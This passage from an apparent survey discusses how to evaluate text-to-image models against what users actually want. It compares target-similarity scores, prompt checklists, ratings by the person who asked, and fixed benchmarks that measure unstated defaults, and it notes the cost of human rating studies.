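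Even with better simulation, a hidden target would still specify every detail, while a real wish leaves many open. If the target for the card-night picture showed beagles, a picture with terriers would score lower for similarity, even though the host has no opinion about breeds. A checklist based on the prompt makes the opposite mistake and treats the medium as if it mattered as little as the breed. Pranav M R and colleagues recognise that similarity to a target isn't the same as satisfaction, and that real users may have vague or changing wishes or want the system to decide.

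### Ratings by the person who asked

The most direct solution is to let people bring their own requests and judge the results. Wen and colleagues did this to test a tool that asks users questions in pictures. If someone types "an app icon for hiking", the tool might show a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail, and ask which should be the main element. It adds each choice to a list of requirements that the user can edit, then writes the final prompt from that list. Participants rated the tool higher than ordinary prompting.

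Ratings like these can reflect things that no outsider knows, such as the host's wish for lamplight, and they give no weight to details the user doesn't care about. They are harder to interpret when the process changes what people want. Wen and colleagues found that their tool helped participants discover preferences they couldn't put into words at first. Someone who began with no particular icon in mind and picked the mountain from four pictures will later judge the result as someone who wants a mountain. The user may be happy with the result, but the higher rating doesn't show whether the tool uncovered an existing wish or supplied one that it could easily fulfil.

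Researchers could separate the two by having participants describe the picture they want, including its purpose and anything they would reject, before they use either system. Afterward, participants would rate the result against both that description and what they want now. In the sloth example, the first rating would show that the cityscape was missing, and the second would show whether participants still cared about its absence.

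### How well the case for prompt-only tests holds up

Benchmark designers often avoid unclear requests on purpose. The artists who reviewed the prompts for Qwen-Image-Bench, by Li and colleagues, could discard any that were ambiguous. *InfiHall-Bench* (2026) instructs the language model that writes its prompts to make them "hard but fair", with familiar scenes and visually clear constraints. Wiles and colleagues' "reliable" subset of Gecko2K, which drops the prompts that raters disputed, has a similar effect. This approach makes sense because anyone can rerun a fixed set of clear prompts on any model, and because stated requirements are the part of an intent that other people can check.

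The systems that ask questions strengthen this case. All three end by writing a more detailed prompt and passing it to an ordinary image model. If that model can't draw a van with a cityscape painted on it, finding out that the user wants one doesn't help. Models also get plenty of stated content wrong. Raters for *CulturalFrames* complained about mistakes in stated content more often than about unstated content, and Qwen-Image often failed to draw the opposite of a stereotype even when the prompt asked for it.

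The case is weaker if people take a high score for stated content as a sign that a model also guesses the rest well. The stereotype scores of the four models in *IMPLICIT-Bench* don't fall as faithfulness rises, and standard scores give almost no information about the colour shifts in *DefaultShift*. Unclear requests are also too common for benchmarks to leave out safely. In WeGenBench, which took its topics from real traffic, about 60% of the general prompts name no style.

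A benchmark can measure what a prompt leaves unstated and still be repeatable. *DefaultShift* and *IMPLICIT-Bench* both use fixed prompts and judge models, so anyone can rerun them. They measure a model's defaults by looking at many pictures for the same prompt or by comparing versions of the same scene. An ordinary benchmark could do some of this with little extra work, for example by reporting how often a model draws each kind of bat when the prompt says only "bat". That would show the model's defaults, but not whether a particular user minds them.

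Only the user can say whether a picture matches what they meant, and asking them costs less than one might expect. Pranav M R and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour plus a $2 bonus, or about $2.10 per picture for the median session, which covered six pictures in 53 minutes. Ghosh and colleagues paid $3 per picture in 2023 to have outsiders check simple prompts. The greater difficulty is that testing each new model requires new sessions with people who still want the picture they are asking for, whereas a checklist can be reused for every later model.
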